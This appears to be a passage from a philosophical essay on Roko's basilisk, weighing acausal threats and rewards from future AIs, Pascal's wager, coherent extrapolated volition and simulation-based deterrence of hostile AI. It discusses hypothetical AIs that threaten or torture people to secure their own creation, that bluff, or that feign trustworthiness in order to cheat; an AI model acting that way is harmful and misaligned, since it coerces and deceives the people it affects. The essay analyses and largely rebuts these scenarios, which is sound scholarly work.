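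Suppose that 1,000 people hear of a threat, and that fear raises the number who help from 100 to 150. The AI gains 100 units of value from each person's help and loses 1 unit for each punishment. If these people can't tell a real threat from a bluff, the AI gains 15,000 units from their help whether or not it carries out the threat. Punishing the 850 people who didn't help would lose it 850 units and gain it nothing, even though 50 people did give in to the threat.

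Someone who hopes for a reward has a reason to find out whether the AI would really give it, because an AI that knows she can tell has a reason to give it. Someone facing a threat has no such reason. Yudkowsky thinks that two AIs that badly wanted to cooperate might learn enough about each other to do so confidently, but he asks why a person would go to that trouble to give a blackmailer a motive. In an angry comment under Roko's post in 2010, he had written that the only thing that could give such AIs a motive for blackmail was thinking about them in sufficient detail. Even then, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary details.

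A woman who has worried about the basilisk for months has been thinking about an AI she invented, and she decides whether it carries out its threats. She may still feel that she has already thought about the basilisk in dangerous detail.

Someone could object that people can predict an agent without simulating it. Most people can't guess a strong chess program's next move, but they know it will usually give up a pawn to save its queen. Perhaps a person could likewise work out from general principles that an AI following LDT would punish those who refused to help. If the AI reached its decision by the same reasoning, the prediction and the decision would be linked, like the answers two calculators give to the same sum.

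This could happen in principle, but people can predict the chess program because they know the rules of chess and know that the program is built to win. Nobody has worked out how followers of LDT would bargain, and an AI deciding whether to carry out a threat would also have to consider whether its victims could recognize a bluff. A person who can't recognize one will reach the same frightening conclusion whether or not the AI is bluffing.

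Yudkowsky added that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them. Readers can't assess those obstacles, but the objection he did explain doesn't depend on them.

### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

Even someone who took threats from future AIs seriously would have to decide which AI to obey. One possible AI might punish people who failed to help it, and another might punish people who helped the first.

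Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* explains, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God even if God is unlikely to exist, because the possible benefits of believing are so vast. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could use the same reasoning just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a more awkward possibility, a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

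In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan treats heaven as an enormous but finite good, so that the probabilities of different gods matter. If heaven were infinitely good, any chance of it would be worth infinitely much, and the faintest possibility of a god who saves only skeptics would make disbelief as good a bet as belief. Duncan thinks this can't be right, and gives the example of an urn that holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and another wins if the white one is. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, but the first is obviously better.

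His method carries over to rival AIs. Let *x* be the chance that a person will face an AI that punishes her for refusing to help, and *y* the chance that she will face one that punishes her for helping. If helping costs her *D* and either punishment costs her *L*, she does better by helping when

(*x* − *y*)*L* > *D*.

Suppose the punishment is a million times as bad as the cost of helping. If *x* and *y* are both 100 in a million, the threats cancel and she should keep her money. If *x* is 102 in a million and *y* is still 100, she should help. So opposed threats cancel only when they are almost equally likely, and the worse the punishment, the closer their probabilities have to be.

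Duncan still thinks a modest version of the objection defeats the wager. The wager is meant for people who lack good evidence that God exists, and he argues that such people also lack good evidence that God would favor believers over skeptics. Someone who has no idea which AI will exist is in a similar position. Most AIs would presumably want to exist and few would punish their own supporters, but an AI's rivals would want to exist too, and helping one project can make another less likely to succeed. An AI might also punish people who had given in to a different AI, to discourage blackmail.

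Rival promises can still leave people with a reason to help one of the AIs. Suppose two possible AIs each have a 10% chance of existing, and each would give its own helpers something worth 100 to them. If helping means giving up something worth 1, backing either AI is worth 9 on average, while backing neither is worth nothing. Duncan similarly points out that adding a god who favors Muslims to one who favors Christians does nothing for the nonbeliever. Staying out would be the better choice only if there were more than a 9% chance of an AI that gave 100 to people who had helped neither. Such an AI is easier to imagine than a god who rewards skeptics, because careful developers might want their AI to reward people who had refused to fund reckless projects.

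If people can't tell which demand to obey and so ignore them all, no AI gains from making one. This objection is much weaker if only one project is close to finishing and everyone knows what its AI would want.

### Where the comparison with Pascal fails

RationalWiki's comparison of the basilisk to Pascal's wager gets Roko's aim backwards. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger suspects the error comes partly from a temptation to recast strange ideas as the religious ideas they most resemble.

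Pascal's mugging is a closer match, because nothing in it is infinite. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes it as a threat of astronomical punishment that the victim thinks is almost certainly empty, but still likely enough to be real that giving in is the better bet. In its example, the victim is an AI that wants paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives up a tiny amount of resources. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true could make the AI comply.

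In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the passage where they agree on the terms. Pascal values the contents of his wallet as much as one extra happy day, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can work magic and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days on average, so Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. Pascal could protect himself from threats with a policy of refusing them, but that policy doesn't cover promises, so he has to decide how likely the mugger's story is to be true.

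Someone who fears Roko's AI may be reasoning like Pascal in that dialogue, multiplying a tiny probability by a terrible harm. She has better grounds than he has for thinking that the other party will exist, since many people are trying to build advanced AI and nobody has good reason to believe in the mugger's magic. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case in between, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, and on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on claims of magic powers.

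The comparison with Pascal's wager fails because God's reason to save believers doesn't depend on anyone predicting him accurately. Knowing almost nothing about God may make a believer less confident, but it doesn't make God less likely to reward her. With an acausal threat, a person's ignorance of the AI does make punishment less likely, because it removes the AI's reason to punish.

For the same reason, imagining a worse punishment doesn't make the argument stronger, even though the threat can always be made bigger, as in Pascal's mugging. If a frightened donor imagines a punishment a thousand times as bad, the AI has no more reason to carry it out, because she still can't tell whether it would. The remaining risk is that an AI would hurt people out of spite or by mistake. The chance of that isn't zero, and she could multiply it by a huge harm too, but then she would be worrying about a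 badly made AI rather than an acausal threat. She would also have to consider AIs that might be spiteful toward people who had helped.

### When a weak link might be enough

Soares's case against bargaining is most convincing when the AI has to give up half the universe, but many people would be delighted with far less. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of everything the AI could reach. If the AI has to give up only that much, even a very weak link between its policy and people's choices might be enough for a bargain.

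The break-even condition for rewards supports this reply. With *B* as the value of one person's help, *c* as the cost of a reward, and *p* and *q* as the chances that she helps with and without a policy of rewarding, the condition is the same as

(*p* − *q*)/*p* > *c*/*B*.

The left side is the share of the help that the AI would lose if it stopped rewarding people. For a reward of half the universe, this share has to be more than one half, which is why the engineer had to be such a good judge. For a reward of one star system, it only has to be more than 10⁻²⁴.

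Suppose there are 8 billion people, a tenth of whom would help the AI regardless. Each person's help is worth a billion units to the AI, and each reward uses one unit. If a policy of rewarding helpers leads one more person to help, the AI gains a billion units and uses about 800 million on rewards, so the policy is worthwhile. If it leads nobody else to help, the AI wastes the 800 million. If the AI instead threatens to punish people who don't help, and each punishment also uses one unit, it would have to punish about 7.2 billion people. The threat would therefore have to bring in at least eight extra helpers to be worthwhile.

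Soares replies that even with a star system at stake, an AI could become confident enough that a given person's choice didn't depend on its own. Getting a probability down to 10⁻²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses that all come up heads. An AI with the resources of a star could gather that much by studying brain scans and records of what the person looked at. It could probably tell if the person had never examined the part of the program that settled the question. It could then adopt a policy of rewarding only people who were able to check.

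This is a good reply if the records are good. An AI that had lost them might prefer to reward everyone who helped, rather than risk a policy that would have deterred the few people who could tell what its policy would be. Soares also seems too confident about how minds that don't exist yet would interpret evidence about people.

But people who rely on their impressions may be slightly more likely to help an AI that plans to cheat, because it will put more effort into seeming trustworthy than an honest one. In that case *p* is smaller than *q*, and even the smallest reward makes the AI worse off.

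It is also unclear which decisions an AI would consider linked to its own. One AI might see a link with anyone who reasons roughly as LDT recommends, while another might see one only with near-exact copies of its own program. Each might still hold its view after thinking it over, so greater intelligence would not necessarily bring them to agree. An early supporter hoping for a star system would need to know which kind of AI was coming, and she could only guess at that as well.

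## Extrapolated volition: whose wishes count, and whether past conduct matters

Premise 5 of Roko's argument is that an AI built on human values would approve of the punishment. His AI was supposed to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so whether the premise is true depends on which people the AI consults and what they would want on reflection.

### What CEV extrapolates

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

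To extrapolate someone's volition, the AI works out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person she wishes she were. It also imagines her maturing alongside other people. It makes these changes only to a model of her mind.

Her wish to be a better person matters most for premise 5. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

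The AI then looks for wishes on which people's volitions agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If it can't find anything that humanity wants, it should shut down safely or call its programmers instead of guessing.

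Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect more agreement than politics suggests. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, or on impulses people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side in a feud wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up.

CEV is indirect because the programmers give the AI a question to answer instead of a list of values. Yudkowsky doesn't trust anyone to write the list, himself included. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in combat. Asking it what they would want if they understood more might have spared their descendants such deaths. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. Arbital says CEV is much too difficult a goal for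 the first superhuman AI but might suit the second.

### Would people want the threat carried out?

The obvious reply to Roko is that nearly everyone who thought carefully about torture and blackmail would reject them. CEV gives this reply some support because a wish to see ungenerous donors suffer resembles Fred's wish to kill Steve, and much of that wish would probably disappear if people were closer to who they wanted to be.

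Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to heed objections more readily than it acts on distant, puzzling wishes. He imagines an 80% chance that our far more advanced selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Torturing donors would be a very specific action, so under this rule it would need wide agreement.

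This protection is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky says in the same paper that he has changed his mind about these rules. He now thinks they belong to a society that people might choose afterward, and that the initial dynamic should include them only if they don't make it too hard to change. He also refuses to include a list of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong.

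He takes seriously the possibility that most people would still be selfish after extrapolation. They wouldn't vote to torture themselves, but 80% of humanity might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds. Selfishness wouldn't protect Roko's donors either. If 10,000 people knew about existential risk and gave too little, the other eight billion could approve of punishing them at no risk to themselves. The donors would have to rely on their own strong objections and on other people caring about them.

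As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests a Last Judge, a person who looks at the planned outcome before the AI acts and can only let it proceed or stop it. The judge might stop a good future, as ancient Greeks might have done if they were horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. Yudkowsky would also limit programmers to about three attempts at defining CEV, because with many more they could keep trying until they got the answer they liked.

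So the definition of CEV doesn't rule out torture. The reply to Roko relies on a prediction that people wouldn't want it, which seems fairly safe when the torture would gain them so little.

Even if nearly everyone is kind, a cruel minority could do a lot of damage under the wrong bargaining rules. Arbital discusses Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view has a limited amount of influence and can spend it on whatever it cares about most. This helps a small group that strongly objects to hurting animals, since few other people would spend much influence on hurting them. But in a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original version, in which the parties bargain from a starting point where each has a random chance of becoming dictator.

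Suppose that 1% of people want everyone else to be in hell, that the other 99% would create a heaven for all, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails and a randomly chosen person decides the outcome, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Their threat is credible because they would choose hell anyway. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out random dictatorship as a starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who wouldn't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

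### If the wishes were strictly utilitarian

Roko defended the punishment on utilitarian grounds, so it matters whether extrapolation would turn everyone into strict utilitarians, who care only about the total of happiness and suffering. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation is unlikely to settle on a single principle, because people also value love, fairness, liberty, mischief and much else. But if some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, CEV would adopt its conclusion.

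People's wishes would then no longer exclude torture on principle, and whether it was justified would depend on the numbers. Take the earlier case in which 1,000 people know of the threat, ten are persuaded to give everything, and the AI punishes the other 990, or 99 people for each gift. If one punishment is as bad as ten deaths, each gift has to save more than 990 lives to justify the punishments. About 104 people die every minute, so a gift that brought the AI forward by ten minutes would be enough. A strict utilitarian who accepted these assumptions would have to approve of the punishments.

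A strict utilitarian would also have to believe that the gifts depended on what the AI would really do. If the donors couldn't tell a real threat from a bluff, the 990 punishments would cause suffering for no benefit. She would object to that at least as firmly as anyone, because she sees no value in making people suffer just because they deserve it. She would also prefer a reward to a punishment if it worked equally well, because a reward makes the person who gets it happier. Strict utilitarianism therefore makes premise 5 much more plausible, but it doesn't make the other four any more plausible.

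Roko's utilitarian case also depends on the people an earlier AI would have saved. At the current death rate, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay. They would have the most to gain from Roko's threat, but CEV as Yudkowsky proposed it would leave them out of its extrapolation base, the set of people whose wishes it takes as its starting point. It would include the ungenerous donors who were still alive.

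### Why Yudkowsky starts with the living

Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate the volition of everyone now alive. He says the programmers are ordinary people who haven't earned a larger vote than anyone else, and that favoring some would give people a reason to fight over who builds the AI. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and cautious and who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them to include the whole world, and they would give him the same advice, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

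Arbital describes the living as a Schelling point, meaning a choice people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The people whose wishes count include young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. They couldn't oppose the project, but they will live in the future the AI shapes, and ignoring powerless people seems worse when they are alive than when they are dead.

Arbital's reasons for leaving out the dead are mostly practical. It concedes that some of them contributed, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, and that their wishes would not be very alien. But the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't complain about being left out. If living people would, on reflection, want Szilard to have a say, their extrapolated wishes can give him one.

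This last argument could also justify a much smaller base. The AI's builders could extrapolate only themselves, and trust their better selves to include everyone else if that was right. Arbital acknowledges this problem, and answers that other living people, unlike animals and the dead, can get angry or withdraw their support. That explains why a project would want to include living people, but it doesn't show that the dead have no claim to be included.

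A reader's comment under the Arbital article also disputes that the living are the obvious choice, because a rich person might want votes in proportion to current influence and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal votes would be a poor way to secure the cooperation of researchers, investors and regulators, since they would greatly reduce the influence of nearly all of these people.

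### What the dead wanted

Satisfying someone's wish can mean making what they wanted happen. An AI that leaves a valley wild because a woman asked it to before she died satisfies her wish in this sense. Some people think the dead can't have a claim because nothing we do now can benefit them. They are right if satisfying a wish means giving someone a pleasant feeling instead.

A comparison with space makes this less strange. A man can want his brother in another country to be safe, even if he will never hear how he is. If he can want something to happen where he isn't, it is hard to see why he can't want something to happen when he isn't alive. If he only wanted to feel reassured, he wouldn't mind someone attacking his brother as long as he never found out.

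This shows that we can still fulfill some wishes of the dead, but not how much weight those wishes deserve. Suppose a conservationist leaves money to protect rainforests, and his grandchildren spend it on filling the Earth with puppies and pandas and wiping out nearly every other species. They seem to have wronged him. It is much harder to believe that we wrong someone who died in 1800 by allowing interracial marriage, though Yudkowsky points out that it would have disgusted even most abolitionists of the time.

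Coherent extrapolated volition has an advantage over simply obeying the dead because it is based on what they would have wanted if they had known more. Some would presumably have dropped their prejudices. But the AI can't scan the brain of someone who died in 1800. It might have her letters, but for most of the dead it would have nothing. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so with equal votes the dead would outnumber the living by more than eleven to one, and the AI's guesses about people who left no trace would determine nearly everything. Giving the dead less weight would avoid this and still cover many wishes that take little effort to grant, such as looking after graves and monuments.

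There can also be an acausal reason to respect the dead, but it applies to few of them. A woman may be happier today because she knows that her husband would carry on her projects if she died. She has lived with him for years and wouldn't believe this if it weren't true, so his choice after her death matters to her while she is alive. A farmer in 1300 had no such knowledge of us, so he couldn't have acted differently if we had been less respectful.

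### Animals and digital minds

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects to an extrapolation base that contains only humans. He compares it to extrapolating only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Everyone else would then have to hope that those people came to care about them. We wouldn't accept this, even though reflection might make the chief executive kind, and Moret thinks animals would depend on us in the same way.

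He expects excluded animals to do worse than excluded humans would, because people care less about beings unlike them and already cause immense suffering on factory farms for the sake of taste. He worries even more about digital minds, which could take very few resources to copy and could suffer without anyone being sure of it. He therefore proposes a base of all sentient beings. He considers even a small chance of astronomical suffering a very strong reason for this, although other considerations could outweigh it.

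Arbital argues against including animals, first because people's extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway if they matter, and including them would make a mistake permanent if they don't. Its second point is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible. For example, animals with godlike intelligence might choose to rule over other animals that suffer. Moret replies to the first point that doubt about whether a being matters is a reason to be careful with it, not to exclude it. He also argues that programmers can't let the AI decide whose wishes to extrapolate, because that has to be settled before it can ask anyone.

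The programmers of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) leave most moral questions to the AI but decide for themselves whose wishes count, which is a strong reason not to treat CEV as neutral.

Moret also has to account for beings who don't exist yet. His AI serves everyone who exists at a given moment and adds new beings as they appear. If it instead served everyone who would exist after it acted, it could fill the universe with simple minds that were easy to please. Under his rule, existing beings have a say in which new ones the AI creates, knowing that the new ones will have a say too.

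This doesn't stop people from changing the base before the AI starts. The night before, someone who expected every digital mind to count could run a billion copies of one that shared her opinions.

### Fixing the date

If the base is living humans, people could try milder versions of the same trick, such as prolonging the lives of those they agree with or killing those they don't. One person is only about one eight-billionth of the total, so this would rarely be worth the trouble, but a government might try it on a larger scale.

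One solution is to fix the base at a particular date. If the base were everyone alive on 1 January 2020, a person would count whether or not she lived to see the AI, and nobody could gain by killing her. The date must already have passed when people learn of it. If the programmers announced 1 January 2035, everyone would have until then to change who was alive.

A date in the past has drawbacks too. It leaves out people born after it and includes people who have since died, whose wishes the AI would have to reconstruct. Whoever picks the date also has some power, because an earlier date favors the old over the young.

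The date works only if people who might otherwise kill expect the AI to honor it. Programmers can create that expectation by writing the date into the AI and telling everyone. If they leave the date open, the AI has to choose after any murders have happened, too late for its choice to cause fewer of them. It might still count the victims out of fairness. It also has an acausal reason to count them if potential killers could have foreseen its choice, because people who expected it to count the victims would not have had this motive to kill them.

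Another proposal is to use CEV twice. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of the living just to decide who should count, and then start again with everyone on that list, which might include people who had recently died or were about to be born. Whether someone counted would then depend less on whether they happened to be alive on a given day. But the living would still write the list, and under ordinary CEV they could already include more people if they wanted to. Making the step compulsory helps only if they would otherwise have been too selfish to take it, and such people might write a selfish list. A powerful group that disliked the rule would also have one more reason to seize control before the AI started.

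### A larger say for contributors

Everyone in the base could have an equal vote regardless of what they had done. Yudkowsky prefers this, and strongly dislikes the idea of giving wiser or kinder people more weight, because it comes close to taking the vote away from everyone else. Yet Arbital describes a procedure that gives contributors a special role, to protect against a selfish majority:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive.
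2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks only whether the first result is acceptable.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore the welfare of others if they had the power to.
4. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely.

Arbital suggests several ways to measure a person's contribution, such as what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. By the last measure, a poor donor who gave everything could count for more than a billionaire who gave a larger sum. Roko's AI applied a similar standard when it threatened people who didn't give all their disposable income, but in Arbital's case a low score only means less weight in a vote.

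The procedure has an acausal problem of its own. Suppose a selfish majority wants to legalize owning artificial people as slaves. Their extrapolated versions know that the contributors will review the result, so they ask for something just mild enough to pass. The contributors approve it, but they have changed the outcome without rejecting anything, because the voters predicted what they would reject. To limit the contributors to a simple yes or no, the AI has to remove any worry about the review from its model of each voter. It also has to remove the contributors' thoughts about whether they could get something better by refusing, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

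### How the rules change what people do today

Besides votes, an AI might have enormous wealth to distribute, and people who can predict how it will share that wealth have a reason to change what they do now.

Suppose that 100 people will share 10,000 units if the AI turns out well, and will get nothing otherwise. The chance of success is 50%. One of the 100 is deciding what to do for the next year. She could:

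- take more control of the AI, which would double her 1% stake but lower the chance of success to 49%;
- work on safety, which would raise the chance to 51%;
- bring into existence five people who share all her aims, which wouldn't affect the chance.

The table shows how many units she and any such allies could expect on average. If she did none of these things, the figure would be 50 under every rule. The table assumes that if the AI rewards past help, a year of safety work doubles her share, and that if the AI ignores the past, her cause gets 100 units whatever she does.

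| How the AI divides the wealth | Taking control | Safety work | Adding five allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By control of the AI | 98 | 51 | 50 |
| Equally among everyone alive | 49 | 51 | 286 |
| Wherever it does most good, ignoring the past | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| By past help | 49 or less | 102 | 50 |

If AI companies kept their profits, the wealth would be divided roughly by control. That division pays her nearly twice as much to do what makes disaster more likely.

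Equal shares remove that temptation but reward her for adding people. This probably matters little for human children if advanced AI arrives soon, but it would matter a great deal if digital copies counted. Equal shares also make everyone alive at the time an owner of the future and leave later generations dependent on what those owners choose to give them.

If the AI ignores the past, it creates neither of these bad incentives, but it gives her little reason to help. If a year of safety work is as bad for her as losing 5 units and she is selfish, she won't do it to gain 1. She would if she cared about the other 99 people, who together gain 99. She might even oppose the AI, because an AI that gave no special weight to people who already existed might prefer to replace her with someone happier.

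Rewarding past help seems to give the best result, but it can encourage gambling. Suppose a developer can launch a reckless project with a 10% chance of success, or stand aside for a careful rival with a 15% chance, and everyone dies if the attempt fails. The AI will give 1,000 units of reward to whoever made the attempt succeed and 100 to everyone else. Launching the reckless project is worth 100 units to her on average and standing aside is worth 15, so she launches it even though it is more likely to kill everyone. The AI can't penalize her for failing, because if she fails it will never exist.

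A cap on rewards would help. In this example, she stands aside if the reward is below 150 units, because a 10% chance of 150 is worth the same as a 15% chance of 100. But a cap that low would also give people little reason to make a large sacrifice. It would be better for the AI to judge her by what she had good reason to expect when she acted. It would then see that she had made disaster more likely and was lucky, and could give her less than an ordinary share, or nothing. It would have to go by the evidence she had instead of what she believed, or the most overconfident people would get the largest rewards.

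In this example, losing her share is enough to deter her, because if she gets nothing even when the reckless project succeeds, standing aside is worth 15 units more to her. The example therefore counts against the view, which some would hold, that only severe punishment could deter reckless people. That view would bring back something like Roko's threat. An AI could also take away part of someone's share without making anyone suffer.

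A person who did much good before the AI existed may still do harm with vast resources afterward, so it seems safer to reward her with a comfortable life than with control over a large part of the future. It is probably most sensible for the AI to put nearly all resources where they do the most good and keep a small share for people who helped wisely.

All of this depends on people today having some idea of what the rule will be. In the simplest case, the builders have announced the rule and designed the AI to follow it.

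### Debts to earlier generations

People already do a good deal for the dead. They carry out their wills, name streets and children after them, and fill museums with their work. People sometimes ask charitable funders to pay for a project they have already finished, saying they did it only because they expected the funder to pay. This is close to a real case of a reward that motivates people because they predict it. But funders also have ordinary reasons to pay, since they want other people to start useful projects next year.

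People are also selective about whom they honor. They preserve a cathedral and ignore its builders' views on women or the treatment of heretics. This suggests that later agents mostly reward earlier people for things they themselves value. If an AI does the same, someone who hopes for a reward should worry less about its decision theory than about whether it will share her values.

A more ambitious acausal argument for respecting the past relies on the similarity between generations. Each would like the next to respect its wishes, and each reasons in much the same way about whether to respect the wishes of the last. If we ignore our ancestors, our descendants will probably ignore us for the same reasons, so we might do better to follow a general norm of giving earlier people's wishes some weight. On this view, acausal reasoning leads people to ordinary conduct, such as keeping promises and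 not interfering with what belongs to others.

The main objection is that such a norm might bind us to our ancestors' morality. Many of them would have wanted us to punish homosexuality, and it would be absurd to do so in the hope that our descendants will respect our opinions. We could limit the norm to wishes that would survive extrapolation, or to what people wanted for their own graves, money and projects rather than how they wanted others to live. Either limit would exclude most of the cases that make the norm look bad. The conservationist's wishes about the pandas would still count, at least for how his own money was used.

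The link between different generations' decisions may also be weak. Few people in the past thought about their ancestors in this way, and our descendants may decide on grounds that have nothing to do with ours. The argument is weaker still for an AI, because it may reason very differently from the people who lived before it and doesn't need their respect. But if it expects later AIs to replace it, it is also an earlier agent and may want them to respect its wishes.

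## Simulated pasts and bargains for human survival

An agent who lives before advanced AI usually knows that she does, because no such AI exists yet and anything it might do to her is still to come. She can't be so sure if a later agent could build simulated worlds that their inhabitants couldn't distinguish from the original. If she might be living in one, her choice could affect what the simulator does to her next through ordinary causation.

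Newcomb's problem shows how much the possibility of being simulated can matter to a follower of CDT. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the player, and the player wants the real player to get the money, whether or not that is her. If she is the simulated player, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one. If she is the real player, taking only that box loses her $1,000. If both are equally likely, taking one box gains $500,000 on average and costs $500. She should take one box as long as the chance that she is in the simulation is above about one in a thousand, and this reasoning doesn't rely on logical links.

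An agent that follows CDT normally ignores predictions that others have already made. Simulation could therefore influence an AI even if premise 2 of Roko's argument is false. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes using simulation to protect people from a hostile AI, though such an AI might also use it to threaten them.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

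In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so the duplicate is reading the message too. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

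The Force can't harm the real Dr. Evil, but he can't tell from his memories whether he is the real one, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga argues that he should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate. If he would rather give up his plan than risk torture, he should surrender.

Elga uses the example of a man named Al to argue for even odds between being the original and being the duplicate. Researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they copy Al while he sleeps. If the coin lands heads, they let only Al wake up, and if it lands tails, they let only the duplicate wake up. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. That answer is consistent only if he was evenly split beforehand about whether he was Al or the duplicate. If he had been 90% sure that he was Al, he would have given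 a 9% chance to the coin landing heads and his being Al, and a 9% chance to it landing tails and his being the duplicate, so on waking he should think heads 50% likely. With an even split, the two figures are 5% and 45%, and heads stays at 10%.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call Elga's reasoning circular. The arithmetic suggests this is because only someone who already thought the possibilities equally likely would have reason to agree that he learns nothing from waking. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are even.

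But surrendering can make sense for Dr. Evil even if he is probably the original. If torture would be 1,000 times as bad for him as giving up his plan, he should surrender unless he is more than 99.9% sure that he is the original.

Elga is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains that shared his experiences and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could have responded by making thousands of its own.

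### Could an AI do this to people alive today?

Many of the people a future AI wanted to threaten might be dead by the time it exists, and it would have to reconstruct them from whatever information survived. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, but it doesn't record their memories, which differ even between identical twins. Letters, photographs and messages would help, though most of what happens in a life leaves no record. If 100 yes-or-no facts about a woman's childhood left no trace, the AI would have to choose among about 10³⁰ different childhoods that fit the evidence equally well.

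In a comment on Matolcsi's proposal, Alexey Turchin suggests getting around this by using a quantum device to fill in the missing information at random. On the many-worlds interpretation, people in other branches would be doing the same, so every possible person would come back somewhere, and a guess that was wrong in one branch would be right in another. This might comfort someone who wants the dead to live again, but it is much less useful for punishing a particular person, because in almost every branch the AI would be hurting someone who had never lived.

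A reconstruction can be inaccurate and still convince the person reconstructed. A woman whose childhood the AI had made up would remember it as vividly as other people remember theirs. People therefore can't rule out being reconstructions just because their memories are detailed.

Whether an AI's copy of a dead person would be that person depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If that requires the same living body, copying can't bring back the dead. If memories and character are enough, an accurate copy might be the original person. But the AI could make two copies, and two different people can't both be identical to the original. Parfit concluded from cases like this that we should care less about identity than about how much of someone's mental life continues.

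Dr. Evil can ignore this dispute, because he is in trouble as long as he might be the duplicate. That is true even if he believes the duplicate isn't Dr. Evil and doesn't care what happens to the duplicate.

A person alive today is in a much better position than Dr. Evil, because no reliable source has told her that duplicates of her exist. Elga's principle applies only within a single world. It doesn't require anyone to think that she is as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body, since those are different ways for the whole world to be. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI will ever copy her, the chance that she is a copy is also at most about 1 in 1,000, even if that AI would make a million copies. (Some philosophers would remove this ceiling, because they think that a world with more people like her in it is more probable for that reason.)

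She can also ask why an AI would run such simulations. The Philosophy Defense Force acts while Dr. Evil is still deciding, so its trick can cause him to surrender. A future AI would run its simulations after the original people had made their choices. Simulation gives the person under threat a causal reason to comply, but the AI still needs an acausal reason to make the threat. It has none if the original people couldn't tell whether it was bluffing.

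### From a deterrent to a payment

The idea of using simulations to protect humanity goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 message board that people could deter a dangerous AI before anyone had built it. In his example, the AI's goal is to finish an enormous calculation, and it would wreck the Earth for computing power. People announce in advance that if they manage to build a friendly AI instead, it will simulate dangerous ones and switch off any that harm humanity. A dangerous AI then has to consider that it may be in one of those simulations.

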